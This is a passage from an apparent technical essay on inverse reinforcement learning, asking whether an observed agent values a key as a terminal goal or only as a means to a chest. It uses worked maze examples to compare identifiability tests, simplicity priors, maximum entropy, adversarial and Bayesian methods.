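The coin example fails this test, even though it revealed the chest's reward. Let v₁ and v₂ both be 1 at the start and 0 everywhere else. No action leads back to the start, so both sides of the equation equal 1 there and 0 elsewhere, and neither function is constant. The observer therefore cannot tell a key worth 0 and a coin worth 0.61 from a key worth 0.3 and a coin worth 0.91. The difference does not affect behaviour while the agent must take one or the other exactly once. In a maze where the agent could return to the start and choose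 again, an agent with the second pair of rewards would have more reason to return.

The condition is difficult to check directly, so Rolland and colleagues replaced it with an equivalent test on the transition probabilities. The observer arranges the probabilities and discount factors of both settings in a matrix and computes its rank, which is the number of independent columns. With n states, the reward is identifiable up to a constant if and only if the rank is 2n − 1. All 100 of their randomly generated pairs of environments passed the test, as did a ten-by-ten grid whose two settings differed only in how often the agent slipped onto a neighbouring square.

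Changing only the discount factor worked in that grid too. This requires the same condition that makes a reward identifiable from a single setting when the reward doesn't depend on the agent's actions, and an ordinary maze with walls can meet that condition. But an observer can rarely adjust a person's patience. Comparing two discount factors therefore usually means comparing two agents, such as the fast and slow intensive care units mentioned earlier, and assuming that both want the same things. Lengthening the corridor, which changes the transition probabilities but not the discount factor, is easier because the same agent can face both versions.

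How much the two settings differ also affects accuracy. From 500 choices at odds of 19 to 1, the observer can estimate the advantage of 0.29 only to within about 0.02. An error of 0.02 shifts the estimated reward for the chest by 0.05 when the discount factors are 0.9 and 0.5, but by 1, the chest's entire reward, when they are 0.9 and 0.88. Cao and colleagues warn about this problem in general terms, and Rolland and colleagues give a margin by which two settings must pass the test when the observer has only estimates of the transition probabilities.

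### Interventions on the key

An observer of a real agent is unlikely to have the complete policies that these theorems require. A few well-chosen changes to the maze can still be informative:

| Change | Response | What it suggests |
|---|---|---|
| Remove the chests and put a coin in the opposite direction | Goes for the coin | Any liking for keys is too small to compete with the coin |
| | Goes for the key | It likes keys, acts from habit or still expects a chest |
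| Add spare keys off the route | Walks past them | Any liking for extra keys is too small to repay the detour |
| | Fetches them | It likes keys, or wants a spare in case it loses the first |
| Hand out a free key at the start | Goes straight to the chest | It needed a key only for the chest, or one key is enough for it |
| | Fetches the usual key as well | It likes collecting keys, or acts from habit |
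| | Keeps the key and leaves the chest shut | It likes holding a key more than opening the chest |
| Lengthen the delay | Switches to the snack | The key's appeal came largely from the chest |
| | Still takes the key | It likes keys, is more patient than the observer thought, values the chest more highly or hasn't noticed the change |

The free key can show whether the agent is rewarded for picking up keys or for holding them, which the other changes may miss. Opening the chest uses up the key, so an agent rewarded for holding one has a reason to wait. With gamma at 0.95, a reward of 0.05 on every step adds up to 1 over an unlimited future, so an agent that gets more than 0.05 per step from holding a key would never open a chest worth 1. An agent rewarded only for picking up a key would have no such reason to leave the chest shut.

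Most of the responses in the table have more than one explanation, so the observer needs to combine changes. For example, if the agent fetches a key when there are no chests, the observer can also block its usual path to find out whether it likes keys or is acting from habit.

### Outcome devaluation

Psychologists who study animal learning use a test with the same logic, called outcome devaluation. A rat first learns to press a lever for food. The experimenter then takes the lever away and makes the food unattractive, for instance by making the rat ill after it has eaten some. Finally, the rat gets the lever back, but pressing it no longer produces food. Rats in a comparison group become ill after eating a different food, so any general effect of illness on pressing shows up in both groups.

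The experimenter withholds the food in the last stage so that the rat cannot learn during the test that pressing leads to something unpleasant. If the rat presses less than the comparison group, it must be combining two things it learned separately: that the lever brings this food and that the food is no longer good. The lever corresponds to the key and the food to the chest. Rats typically do press less after moderate training, as we would expect if pressing was only a means of getting the food. After very long training they often keep pressing, which psychologists usually interpret as habit.

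A rat that keeps pressing the lever could also have come to enjoy pressing it. The test is therefore better at showing that an act is a means than that it is an end.

In the maze, the observer could let the agent see that the chest is now empty, without letting it fetch a key, and then return the agent to the start. Unlike removing the chest, this leaves the maze looking the same. An agent acting from a habit triggered by familiar surroundings would therefore still fetch the key, while one that wanted it only for what was in the chest would have no reason to.

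### Fixed goals, correct beliefs and habits

All these tests assume that the agent has the same goals before and after the change. Amin and colleagues build this assumption into their definition of the problem by dividing a person's reward into a known part that belongs to the task, such as parking a car, and an unknown part that stays the same in every task, such as courtesy to other drivers. The assumption may be false for an agent that is still learning or an animal that is getting hungrier.

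The theorem of Cao and colleagues partially checks the observer's assumptions. If the settings are value-distinguishing, either exactly one reward fits both sets of behaviour, up to a constant, or none does. If none fits, at least one assumption is wrong, but the result does not show which. In the maze with 120 states and four actions, two policies contain 720 independent numbers, while a reward contains 479, ignoring the constant. If the reward is the same in both settings, the policies must therefore satisfy 241 independent constraints, and most changes of goal would violate some of them.

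Small experiments lack this protection. The coin example has only two measurements and two unknowns, so some reward will fit whatever the agent does. Suppose the agent values only the chest in the first session, but by the second, with gamma at 0.5, it has also come to value keys at 0.4. It will choose the key 19 to 1 in both sessions. The observer will then conclude that the chest is worth nothing to the agent, although the agent values the chest as much as before.

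The agent must also understand the change. If it believes the corridor is still ten steps long, it will take the key whether or not it likes keys. Rawat and Rust write that economists usually assume rational expectations, meaning that people's beliefs match the true transition probabilities, and they call this a strong assumption. An observer who already knows the reward can infer the beliefs instead. For example, professional tennis players can safely be assumed to want to win, and a study that Rawat and Rust cite inferred what servers believed about their chances from where they aimed. In the maze, the observer is uncertain about both the agent's beliefs and its goals.

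An observer could let the agent explore the longer corridor before the test. This makes the agent less likely to hold a mistaken belief, but it also gives it time to form new habits or tastes. Outcome devaluation avoids some of this difficulty by changing what the outcome is worth without changing how the agent can reach it.

An observer using the two-setting method can mistake a habit for a terminal goal. Suppose an agent acts purely from habit and makes the same choices with the same probabilities in both settings. If the settings are value-distinguishing, the equations hold only when v is constant, so the recovered reward is the log-policy reward described earlier plus a constant. The method therefore gives a unique but wrong answer, and more data from the same two settings would only make the estimate more precise. To detect the habit, the observer has to put the agent in a situation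 for which it has no established response, such as the blocked path.

### Predicting behaviour without knowing the goal

An observer who only wants to predict what the agent will do next may not need to know its exact reward. *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (Bellot, Richens and Everitt, 2025) assumes that an agent's behaviour is guided by a world model, an internal picture of how its actions affect the world, and derives bounds on how the agent could behave in environments where nobody has observed it. These bounds are theoretical limits on prediction from behaviour alone, so a better inference algorithm would not overcome them.

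In the key example, behaviour can leave the agent's beliefs uncertain as well as its goals. An agent that has only lived in mazes with chests may or may not think keys are useful elsewhere, and its past behaviour can be the same in either case, even if the observer knows exactly what it wants. Bellot and colleagues also make the strong assumption that a world model guides the agent, which might not hold for an agent that acts from habit.

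Results on particular environments are more encouraging. Rolland and colleagues simulated agents on a grid where wind pushed them about. Like the rain in the earlier example, the wind was beyond the agents' control, so observing any number of agents would not reveal the full reward. Observing agents under different wind conditions still narrowed it down, though agents after the fourth added nothing. Every reward that fitted the first four agents predicted the right behaviour under any new distribution of winds. Rolland and colleagues prove that, in general, predictions carry over to a new environment exactly when observing an agent there would reveal nothing more about the reward.

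Rolland and colleagues found the same in a model of a firm deciding how much to invest while its productivity varied by chance. The two observed settings left the reward far from determined, since the matrix had rank 552 and full identification would have required 799. Yet all the rewards that fitted gave the correct prediction for a third setting, in which productivity was much more volatile. When they also assumed that the reward was a weighted sum of sales, capital and investment, they could recover the weights exactly. That assumption is reasonable for a firm with published accounts, but for the agent in the maze it would mean listing in advance what the agent might want.

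Sometimes the inferred reward is needed in a new environment where nobody can demonstrate the right behaviour. In *Reward Transfer from Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Hao, van der Laan and colleagues (2026) give the example of using preferences inferred from drivers on a closed test track to guide a car on city streets. Inferring the reward from the track data first, then treating it as known when working out how to drive in the city, carries any error in the first step into the second. Hao and colleagues solve for both at once, which removes the main effect of errors in the values estimated from the track data. Errors due to limited data about how each environment works remain. They tested the method in a simulator of sepsis treatment, and the results agreed with their theory.

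The improvement is statistical and does not remove the original ambiguity. Hao and colleagues assume that the reward is the same in both environments. Many rewards fit the demonstrations, and they pick one by fixing the average reward in each state under a chosen policy. Fixing this average plays the same role as the economists' anchor action and carries the same risk.

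## The case that a preference for simple rewards is enough

An observer who cannot change the maze can still choose among the rewards that fit the agent's behaviour, and the obvious choice is the simplest. Explaining the behaviour by the chest alone requires one rewarded event, while explaining it by both the key and the chest requires two, so this observer would conclude that the agent wants the key only as a means to the chest. This argument is appealing because it needs no experiments. But "simple" could mean that the reward is small, is zero almost everywhere, or depends only on the agent's state, and these definitions lead to different conclusions about the key.

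### Penalising large rewards

*Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* proposed choosing the reward that best separates the observed behaviour from the alternatives. The blog post *Inverse Reinforcement Learning* explains how this works when rewards belong to states and the observer knows the whole policy. The observer looks for the rewards that maximise

sum over states of (total worth of the observed action − total worth of the next-best action) − penalty rate × sum over states of |reward|

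The first sum is the margin by which the agent's choices beat the alternatives. In every state, the observed action must also be at least as good as any other. Lecture slides from Brown University (2024) add an upper limit on each reward, because otherwise the observer could increase the margin forever by scaling up the rewards. For a fixed policy, every value is a weighted sum of rewards, so this is a linear programme, which computers can solve quickly. The Gradient's *Learning from humans* explains that the penalty encourages rewards that are non-zero in only a few states, and that raising the penalty rate makes the reward simpler.

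Suppose the agent starts next to the key and can either take it or leave the maze. Once it has the key, it can open the chest or leave. It always takes the key and opens the chest. Gamma is 0.9, the observer knows that leaving is worth 0, and no reward can be above 1. A reward for getting the key increases the margin at the start by 0.9 times its size. A reward for opening the chest increases the margin at the start by 0.81 times its size and the margin at the next choice by 0.9 times its size, which makes 1.71 in total. The programme includes a reward only if it adds more to the margin than it costs:

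| Penalty rate | Reward for key | Reward for chest |
|---|---|---|
| Below 0.9 | 1 | 1 |
| Between 0.9 and 1.71 | 0 | 1 |
| Above 1.71 | 0 | 0 |

With no penalty, the agent seems to want keys as much as chests. With a moderate penalty, the inferred reward is only at the chest, because a reward there helps explain two choices, while a reward at the key explains only one.

In a longer maze, the penalty rate has to fall within a narrow range. Suppose the key is five steps from the start and the chest fifteen, gamma is 0.95, and the agent can leave at every step. A penalty rate of 5 removes the key's reward but leaves the maximum reward on the chest and on each of the nine tiles between the key and the chest. Only a rate between about 9.7 and 10.2 leaves a reward on the chest and nowhere else, and any higher rate removes that too. An observer could find the right rate by raising it until just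 before all the rewards vanish.

The penalty has the opposite effect if the agent makes no choices after taking the key. In the earlier coin example, the agent could only open the chest once it had the key, and every reward that fitted had to satisfy

reward for key + 0.9 × reward for chest − reward for coin = 0.29

A reward of 0.29 for the key is enough to explain the agent's behaviour. A reward for the chest would have to be 0.33, because the chest comes a step later and gamma discounts it. If the chest came ten steps after the key, with gamma at 0.95, its reward would need to be 1.67 times the key's. So an observer who looks for the smallest reward that explains the behaviour will conclude that the agent wants the key for its own sake, and a longer delay strengthens that conclusion.

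### Matching feature counts

Abbeel and Ng (2004), in *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, set out to copy an expert's performance without needing to know the expert's exact reward. They describe each state by a list of features, which are numbers between 0 and 1 that indicate, for example, whether a car has just collided with another. The reward is a weighted sum of these features. A policy's value is then the same weighted sum of its feature counts, where each count is the expected discounted total of a feature over a run.

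Their algorithm starts with any policy and compares its feature counts with the expert's. It finds the weights under which the expert beats all the policies so far by the largest margin, trains a new policy that is optimal for those weights, and repeats. It stops when no weights of limited size give the expert an advantage larger than a chosen tolerance. Some mixture of the policies it has found then has nearly the same feature counts as the expert. The mixture's value is also close to the expert's, whatever the true weights are, because each value is a sum of the feature counts under the same weights.

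This guarantee is useful for copying behaviour, but we can learn little from it about the key's reward. Suppose one feature marks the step on which the agent picks up the key and another marks the step on which it opens the chest. With gamma at 0.95, an expert that takes the key immediately and opens the chest ten steps later has feature counts of 1 and 0.60. If the algorithm's first policy does neither, the weights that best separate it from the expert are proportional to the expert's counts, at 0.86 for the key and 0.51 for the chest. A policy trained on these weights takes the key and opens the chest exactly as the expert does, so the algorithm stops.

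The algorithm copies the expert's behaviour perfectly even if the expert cared only about the chest, but the final weights give the key a higher value than the chest because the key comes first. Abbeel and Ng acknowledge that the algorithm does not necessarily recover the true reward.

Even a policy that matches the expert's feature counts can be wrong if the list of features omits something important. The blog post *Goal completion* describes a rocket that has to dock at a space station. The human pilot accelerates gently to keep the passengers comfortable. The observer's features record how much time has passed and whether the rocket has docked, but not how hard it accelerates. One policy docks three turns sooner by accelerating hard, and another never docks. Choosing randomly between them at the start, with the right probabilities, exactly matches the pilot's feature counts. With gamma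 at 0.95, this mixture leaves the rocket in space about one time in seven and makes the passengers uncomfortable the rest of the time.

The same post proposes adding features that explain the difference between the copied and the observed behaviour. But the observer can always invent a feature that explains the difference perfectly, so they need a short list of plausible candidates beforehand.

### Maximum entropy

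Many mixtures of policies can have the same feature counts, and Abbeel and Ng's method gives no principled way to choose between them. Ziebart, Maas and colleagues (2008), in *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, choose the distribution over paths that matches the observed feature counts and is otherwise as random as possible. "Entropy" is a measure of this randomness. When actions have certain outcomes, the result is

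probability of a path = exp(total reward along the path) / Z

where Z is the sum of the same exponential over all possible paths. Paths with equal rewards are therefore equally likely. If outcomes are uncertain, Ziebart and colleagues multiply by the transition probabilities, an approximation that assumes chance has only a limited effect on behaviour.

The observer then adjusts the weights to make the recorded paths as probable as possible. The direction of each adjustment, the gradient, is

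observed feature counts − feature counts expected under the current weights

If the agent opens chests more often than the current weights predict, the weight on chests goes up.

Listing every path would take too long in a large maze, so the algorithm calculates the expected counts in two passes. The backward pass starts by giving the end of each path a total of 1. For each earlier state, it multiplies the exponential of the state's reward by the total of the state each action leads to, then adds the results. An action's share of this sum is the probability that the agent takes it. The forward pass uses these probabilities to calculate, from the starting state onward, how often the agent will visit each state.

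Suppose the agent chooses between leaving and taking a key that leads directly to the chest. In the recorded runs, it takes the key 95 per cent of the time. Both weights start at 0, so the backward pass gives totals of 1 for leaving and 1 for the key, and the probability of each is a half. The forward pass therefore gives expected counts of 0.5 for the key and 0.5 for the chest. The observed counts are both 0.95, so both gradients are 0.45. With a step size of 1, the updates go as follows:

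| | Weight on key | Weight on chest | Predicted chance of taking the key |
|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 0 | 0 | 50% |
| After one update | 0.45 | 0.45 | 71% |
| After two updates | 0.69 | 0.69 | 80% |
| In the end | 1.47 | 1.47 | 95% |

The two features always occur together, so their gradients are always equal and they share the credit equally. Only the sum of their weights, 2.94, affects the predictions. If the observer had started with a weight of 1 on the chest, the final weights would have been 0.97 for the key and 1.97 for the chest. A penalty on the total size of the weights wouldn't help, because every split of the sum into two positive weights has the same total size. Ziebart and colleagues used an optimiser with an effect similar to such a penalty. It multiplies the weights instead of adding to them as the example does, but equal weights with equal gradients stay equal.

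The credit may shift if the agent can leave with the key. Suppose it opens the chest in 90 per cent of runs, takes the key and leaves in 5 per cent, and leaves immediately in 5 per cent. Leaving with the key is exactly as common as leaving without it, so the key has a weight of 0. The chest has a weight of 2.89. If the agent instead left with the key in 8 per cent of runs and without it in 2 per cent, the key would have a weight of 1.39. The unfinished runs let the observer separate the key's weight from the chest's, much as bumping into walls did earlier, so the observer could not do this if the agent always opened the chest.

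When outcomes are certain, the original maximum entropy IRL algorithm takes future rewards into account when it predicts each action. Its backward pass includes the rewards along the whole remaining path, so in this example the chance of taking the key increases with the weight on the chest. Cao and colleagues' criticism that maximum entropy IRL in effect ignores future rewards therefore does not apply to this case. The credit is still ambiguous because the features occur together.

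Ziebart and colleagues tested the method on more than 100,000 miles of driving by 25 taxi drivers in Pittsburgh. They described roads by 22 features, such as road type and turns, fitted the feature weights to some of the trips and predicted the routes of 7,403 others. On average, the predicted route matched 78.8 per cent of the distance driven. Always predicting the fastest route matched 72.4 per cent. Maximum margin planning, which also looks for rewards under which the demonstrated routes score clearly higher than the alternatives, matched 75.3 per cent.

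The test gave every model the trip's destination, so the algorithm had to infer only what drivers disliked along the way. This is good evidence that IRL can learn such dislikes from ordinary behaviour, but not that it can infer a trip's purpose, which for a taxi driver is presumably to earn the fare in most cases.

### Separating the reward from its shaping

Without further restrictions, the score that adversarial IRL learns ends up as the log-policy reward. Fu, Luo and Levine (2017), in *Learning Robust Rewards with Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, avoid this by splitting the score into two parts:

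score = g(state) + gamma × h(next state) − h(state)

The first part, g, is the estimated reward, and it can depend only on the state. The rest has the form of potential-based shaping, with h as the potential. If an agent values only the chest, h should rise when the agent picks up the key, because the agent is then closer to a reward. g should stay the same until the agent reaches the chest.

Fu and colleagues prove that, with ideal training, g equals the true reward and h equals the value function, each up to a constant, if three conditions hold. The true reward must depend only on the state, an action taken in a given state must always lead to the same next state, and the states must all be linked. Two states are linked if the agent can reach either of them in one step from some third state, or if a chain of such links connects them.

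The last condition is easy to miss. It fails in a maze where every action moves the agent one tile. If the tiles are coloured like a chessboard, each step takes the agent to a tile of the other colour, so no tile leads to both a black tile and a white one. A wall can fix this, because an agent that bumps into it stays on the same colour. The coin example also fails the condition. After taking the key, the agent can only open the chest, so nothing links the chest to the other states and the division of credit remains undetermined.

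Requiring the reward to depend only on the state also rules out some answers in advance. Such a reward can capture an agent's enjoyment of holding a key if the state records what the agent is holding, but to capture enjoyment of the act of picking one up, the state must also record that the agent has just done so. Fu and colleagues prove that only a reward that depends on the state alone can produce the right behaviour however the environment changes. Engineers therefore have good reason to want this kind of reward, but the proof doesn't show that the agent has one.

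Their experiments show how much the restriction can help when it holds. They generated random environments with 16 states, one of which had a reward of 1. The restricted version of their method recovered this reward and led to optimal behaviour after they changed the transition probabilities. A version that let g depend on actions as well did only slightly better than acting at random. The two versions differ only in the restriction, so comparing them isolates its effect better than comparing two separate methods would.

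They also moved a wall in a small maze, so that the agent had to go round the other side to reach its goal. Only the restricted version consistently got there. The rewards from the action-dependent versions encouraged the agent to follow its old path, which was now blocked.

The restricted version did less well with the disabled "ant" described earlier:

| What the disabled ant used | Average score |
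|---|---|
| The true reward | 315.5 |
| Reward from the restricted adversarial method | 130.3 |
| Reward from an earlier adversarial method, states only | −43.4 |
| Reward from the same earlier method, states and actions | −44.8 |
| A policy copied from the original ant | −58.8 |

The restricted method clearly did best among those that had to learn from demonstrations, but it reached only about 41 per cent of the score possible with the true reward. The earlier method failed even with a reward that depended only on states. Fu and colleagues say it also had difficulty learning the original task, so a simple reward does not help if the training method cannot find it.

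The restriction can also lower performance when nothing changes. On Half-Cheetah, a simulated running task, the unrestricted version scored 1,839.8, slightly above the expert's 1,811.2, while the restricted version scored 891.9. The gap was much smaller on the other three tasks. It may be larger on Half-Cheetah because the reward for running depends on something the state does not include.

### Other ways to choose

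More recent work often starts from the whole set of rewards that fit, the *feasible set*, and then chooses one by an explicit rule. One such rule is to take the average. Kim, Deshmukh and colleagues (2026), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator*, credit Lazzati and Metelli with a 2025 method that uses the centre of the feasible set. In the coin example, suppose the observer knows that the coin is worth 0.61 and that the rewards for the key and the chest lie between 0 and 1. The rewards that fit then lie on a straight line. At one end the key is worth 0.90 and the chest 0, and at the other the key is worth 0 and the chest 1. The midpoint is a key worth 0.45 and a chest worth 0.5, which is the mixed explanation from earlier. An average is a sensible compromise if the observer needs a single reward, but using it here means attributing a liking for keys to the agent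 simply because such a liking is possible.

In *Statistical analysis of Inverse Entropy-regularized Reinforcement Learning*, Belomestny, Naumov and colleagues (2025) choose the reward with the smallest average square, weighting each state and action by how often the expert visits it. They prove that this rule selects a single reward and that an observer with enough data can estimate it accurately. But that reward need not be the one the agent has, so they describe it as a representative of the feasible set.

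Applied to single runs of the coin example, the same rule surprisingly explains nearly all of the agent's behaviour as a dislike of coins, worth −0.27, and gives the key and the chest only about 0.01 each. This happens because the agent rarely takes the coin, so a large reward there adds little to the average.

An observer could also assume that some policy, such as choosing at random, earns an average reward of zero in every state. This is a special case of Hao and colleagues' normalisation, which fixes the average reward in each state under a chosen policy. Once the agent has the key, it can only open the chest, so under this assumption the chest must be worth 0. The assumption is false for any agent that likes chests, but the resulting reward still fits the behaviour perfectly.

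All four rules in this table give rewards that predict odds of 19 to 1 in favour of the key:

| Rule | Key | Chest | Coin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smallest total size | 0.29 | 0 | 0 |
| Average, with the coin known to be worth 0.61 | 0.45 | 0.50 | 0.61 |
| Smallest average square | 0.01 | 0.01 | −0.27 |
| Random choice earns zero in every state | 0.15 | 0 | −0.15 |

Choosing the reward with the smallest total size produces a tie, because a reward of −0.29 for coins would do just as well. None of the rules gives the chest-only reward.

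Kim and colleagues study a different source of information, the behaviour of several imperfect demonstrators. The observer states a limit on how far from optimal each demonstrator's behaviour could be, and keeps only the rewards consistent with every limit. Adding a demonstrator can shrink the set of feasible rewards but never enlarge it, as long as the limits are correct.

Kim and colleagues consider "degenerate or sparse rewards" a problem because they may not distinguish the demonstrators from much worse agents. To avoid this, they choose the reward that gives the demonstrators the greatest advantage over a poor baseline policy. In the coin example, the demonstrator takes the key 45 percentage points more often than a baseline that chooses at random. The gap for the chest is also 45 points, but discounting reduces it to about 40, so the method assigns the whole reward to the key. If the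 agent could also leave after taking the key, the baseline would open the chest in only a quarter of runs, and the method would assign the reward to the chest instead.

The test used a grid of 400 tiles with 20 portals that served as shortcuts, and each demonstrator knew how to use only one portal. The measure was how far the best route under the inferred reward fell short of the optimal route. The shortfall was 0.389 with one demonstrator and 0.043 with twenty. A version of maximum entropy IRL barely improved, from 0.564 to 0.550, because it treated common mistakes as preferences. The method therefore has an advantage when nobody demonstrates the whole task well. But the measure tests whether the inferred reward leads to the right behaviour, so a key-only reward could score as well as a chest-only one if both led to the same route.

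Kim and colleagues also let the observer add information about how much better one demonstrator is than another. Suppose a reliable judge says that an agent that takes the key and opens the chest has done much better than one that takes the key and leaves. That verdict is enough to rule out the key-only reward, which would give both agents the same score, so a preference for simplicity adds nothing here.

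### When the chest-only reward is the simplest

A reward for opening chests is a much better explanation when the observer has records from many mazes. Suppose the keys and chests are in different places in each of ten mazes, and the agent starts some runs with a key. One weight on opening chests could explain all ten. A weight on keys would not explain the agent's route to the chest when it starts with a key, and weights on particular tiles would have to change with every maze. Both the preference for simplicity and the variety of the data help here, because some runs show the agent going to the chest when it already has a key.

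The observer must also have a feature for opening chests. If the only features are standing on the chest's tile and holding a key, a weight on the tile alone predicts that the agent will go straight there without a key. To explain why the agent fetches a key first, the observer has to add a weight on holding one. The simplest reward that fits the behaviour then treats holding a key as a terminal goal, even if the agent doesn't value keys for their own sake.

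Abbeel and Ng give a similar example from driving. They suggest that a driver's true reward might be "personal happiness", which is easy to state in English but hard to express as a function of the states of a road. Their own features would include things like collisions and driving in the middle lane, so a goal that is simple in words becomes a long list of weights. An observer who penalises the length of that list is partly measuring how well the features suit the agent.

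An observer can also end up with a denser reward because of how a method treats time. The original maximum entropy model has no discounting, so if only the chest is rewarded, every path that ends there has the same total reward and is equally likely, however indirect it is. To explain why an agent goes directly to the chest, the observer has to add a small penalty for each step. In the taxi study, Ziebart and colleagues found a fixed penalty equivalent to 1.4 seconds for each road segment. In the maze, a discounted chest-only reward could explain the direct route without a step penalty, so which reward is simpler depends on whether the observer counts the discount factor as part of the explanation.

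Even when a sparse reward fits well, it may not be the one that rewards only opening the chest. In the first example, where the agent could leave before or after taking the key, the observer knew that leaving was worth 0. If the observer had to infer that too, a negative reward for leaving would add 1.8 to the margin per unit, compared with 1.71 for a positive reward for opening the chest. At a penalty rate of 1.75, the linear programme would return a reward under which the agent opens the chest only to avoid leaving the maze.

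If the agent's behaviour reveals a liking for keys, an observer who prefers small rewards tends to underestimate it. In the earlier example, an agent that made a detour for a spare key had to value it at about 0.12 or more. An observer who chooses the smallest reward that fits will report 0.12 whether the true value is 0.12 or 0.5. The reported value is therefore safer to read as a lower limit on how much the agent likes keys. Likewise, a reported value of zero means only that the observed choices can be explained without any liking for keys.

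These tests don't show whether agents tend to have simple rewards. In the random environments of Fu and colleagues, only one state had a reward. Abbeel and Ng generated grids in which each region had a 90 per cent chance of being worth nothing. Sparse rewards make sense for programs whose designers reward only success, at least as a description of what the designers intended. We have less reason to expect them in an animal, which may enjoy food, warmth and play for their own sake. An observer who treats simplicity as a prior, as Bayesian methods can, still has to decide how much weight to give it. The observer must also make an assumption about how rational the agent is, because that can't be worked out from simplicity alone.

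## The case for inferring goals by modelling the agent's planning

An observer with a model of how the agent plans can infer its goal using Bayes' rule. The observer lists the goals the agent might have, gives each a prior probability, and works out how likely the agent's actions would be if it were planning to reach that goal. Combining these likelihoods with the priors gives a probability for each goal, so the observer need not settle on one when several fit the behaviour.

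Ramachandran and Amir (2007), in *Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, set out this method for reward functions. They assume a noisily rational agent:

probability of an action ∝ exp(rationality × total worth of the action)

"Rationality" is one divided by the noise level in the earlier examples. The method also assumes that the agent has finished learning and isn't exploring, since otherwise its actions would be weaker evidence of its goals.

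There are usually far too many possible rewards to check one by one, so Ramachandran and Amir's algorithm takes a random walk among them that spends most of its time on the more probable ones. To save computation, it recalculates the best policy only when a step in the walk changes that policy. In tests on random worlds with 10 to 1,000 states, the average of the rewards it visited was much closer to the true reward than the estimate from Ng and Russell's method. The simulated agents were imperfect because one had stopped learning early and the other looked only a limited number of steps ahead.

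The prior also makes assumptions about simplicity explicit. Ramachandran and Amir prove that, when the agent's policy is optimal and fully known, Ng and Russell's penalty on large rewards is equivalent to a prior in which the probability of a reward falls exponentially with its size. An observer who thinks that prior is wrong can choose another.

Ramachandran and Amir suggest a prior for adventure games under which similar states tend to have similar rewards. The state in these games records facts such as whether the agent has a key and whether a door is locked, so two states that differ only in whether the agent has a key would probably have similar rewards. This assumption is reasonable for many games, but it makes a reward for holding keys less likely before any of the agent's behaviour has been observed.

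### A detour for a useless key

The observer compares two hypotheses about the agent in the maze. Under C, it wants only chests, and under K, it also values picking up a key at 3. The observer starts with odds of 1 to 4 for K, a probability of 0.20. Each step reduces the agent's reward by 1, there is no discounting, and the agent's rationality is 1.

If the agent is equally likely to fetch a key it needs under both hypotheses, observing such trips doesn't change the odds, however many there are. In practice, the probabilities differ slightly. Suppose the chest gives a reward of 10 and the whole trip carries a penalty of 2. The agent then makes the trip with probability 0.9997 under C and 0.99998 under K, so observing even a hundred trips raises the probability of K only to 0.205.

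Now the agent makes a two-step detour for a key that opens nothing. Under C, the detour is worth −2 and ignoring the key is worth 0, so the agent makes the detour with probability

exp(−2) / (exp(−2) + exp(0)) = 0.12

Under K, the detour is worth 3 − 2 = 1 and has a probability of 0.73, about six times its probability if K is false. Seeing the detour therefore raises the odds for K from 1:4 to about 1.5:1, a probability of about 0.61. A second detour would raise that probability to 0.90. If the agent had instead walked past the first useless key, the probability of K would have fallen to 0.07.

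How much the observer learns from the detour depends heavily on the agent's rationality:

| Rationality | Chance of detour under C | Chance of detour under K | Probability of K afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.40 | 0.55 | 0.26 |
| 1 | 0.12 | 0.73 | 0.61 |
| 3 | 0.002 | 0.95 | 0.99 |

One detour is weak evidence of what an agent wants if the agent is careless and often wanders off its route, but stronger evidence if the agent is careful and almost never does so without a reason.

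### Doors, keys and gems

Cognitive scientists use the same calculation, which they call inverse planning, to explain how people understand one another. *Modeling the Mistakes of Boundedly Rational Agents* (Alanqary, Lin and colleagues, 2021) traces the approach to Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum (2009). The observer imagines how a rational planner would pursue each possible goal, then works backward from the actions to the goal. In the 2009 model, the planner works out the value of every state in advance and makes mistakes only through random noise in its actions.

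People also make planning mistakes, such as leaving the house without their keys. *Online Bayesian Goal Inference for Boundedly-Rational Planning Agents* (Zhi-Xuan, Mann and colleagues, 2020) presents a model that allows for these mistakes and tests it in a maze called Doors, Keys & Gems. The agent wants one of three coloured gems, some of which are behind locked doors. Each key opens one door and is then used up, so an agent that wastes a key may never reach its gem.

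The modelled agent plans in short stretches. It explores a limited number of states, 38 on average in the main accuracy tests, preferring those that seem to be on short routes to the gem. When it reaches this limit, it walks to the last state it explored and plans again from there. Its estimate of the remaining distance ignores doors, so it may set off towards a gem without the keys it needs.

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues' inference program keeps a set of guesses, each pairing a gem with a partial plan for reaching it. As the agent moves, the program extends the plans and gives more weight to the guesses that predicted the move. In one run, the agent picks up a key that it doesn't need for the red gem, and the program shifts towards the yellow one. The agent then opens a door, turns back and goes for a second key. Only the blue gem requires that key, so the program switches to blue.

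In another run, the agent uses its only key on the first door on the way to the blue gem. It should have collected two more keys first, and now it can't reach the blue gem. The program still infers that the agent wanted the blue gem, because a short-sighted planner would make this mistake. Bayesian IRL with noisy actions favours the red gem. Its noise model favours goals that take less time to reach, so it gives the red gem a higher probability early on and lowers that probability only slightly when the agent later turns away.

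This way of modelling short-sightedness suits sparse rewards. In some earlier models, a short-sighted agent ignores all rewards beyond a certain distance. If the chest is fifteen steps away and the agent considers only the next five, it has no reason to take a key. An observer using such a model would have to attribute the agent's taking a key to noise or a liking for keys. In Zhi-Xuan and colleagues' model, the agent has a rough sense of where the gem is even when it hasn't planned the whole route.

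The accuracy results are less favourable to limited planning than these examples suggest. The table shows how often each method ranked the right gem first after a quarter, a half and three-quarters of each run. Random guessing would be right a third of the time.

| Method | Optimal runs | Suboptimal runs |
|---|---|---|
| Limited planning | 73%, 73%, 80% | 75%, 75%, 70% |
| Bayesian IRL | 33%, 33%, 33% | 33%, 33%, 33% |
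| Bayesian IRL, given the runs in advance | 50%, 67%, 87% | 40%, 55%, 75% |
| Plan recognition | 100%, 100%, 100% | 90%, 70%, 83% |

Ordinary Bayesian IRL did no better than guessing because it could not finish calculating the values of roughly 100,000 states. This computational failure doesn't show that the theory behind the method is wrong. The method had the runs in advance and could use them to choose which states to concentrate on, which would be impossible when watching an agent live.

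Plan recognition, an older method, measures how much longer the agent's route to each gem has become than the shortest route from the start, and treats extra length as a sign that the agent wants something else. It was usually the most accurate method, though it took up to thirty times as long as the limited-planning program. It also assumes that the agent can still reach its goal, so it can't explain the run in which the agent wastes its key. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues add that the accuracy scores don't measure how confident each method was or how its judgements changed over time.

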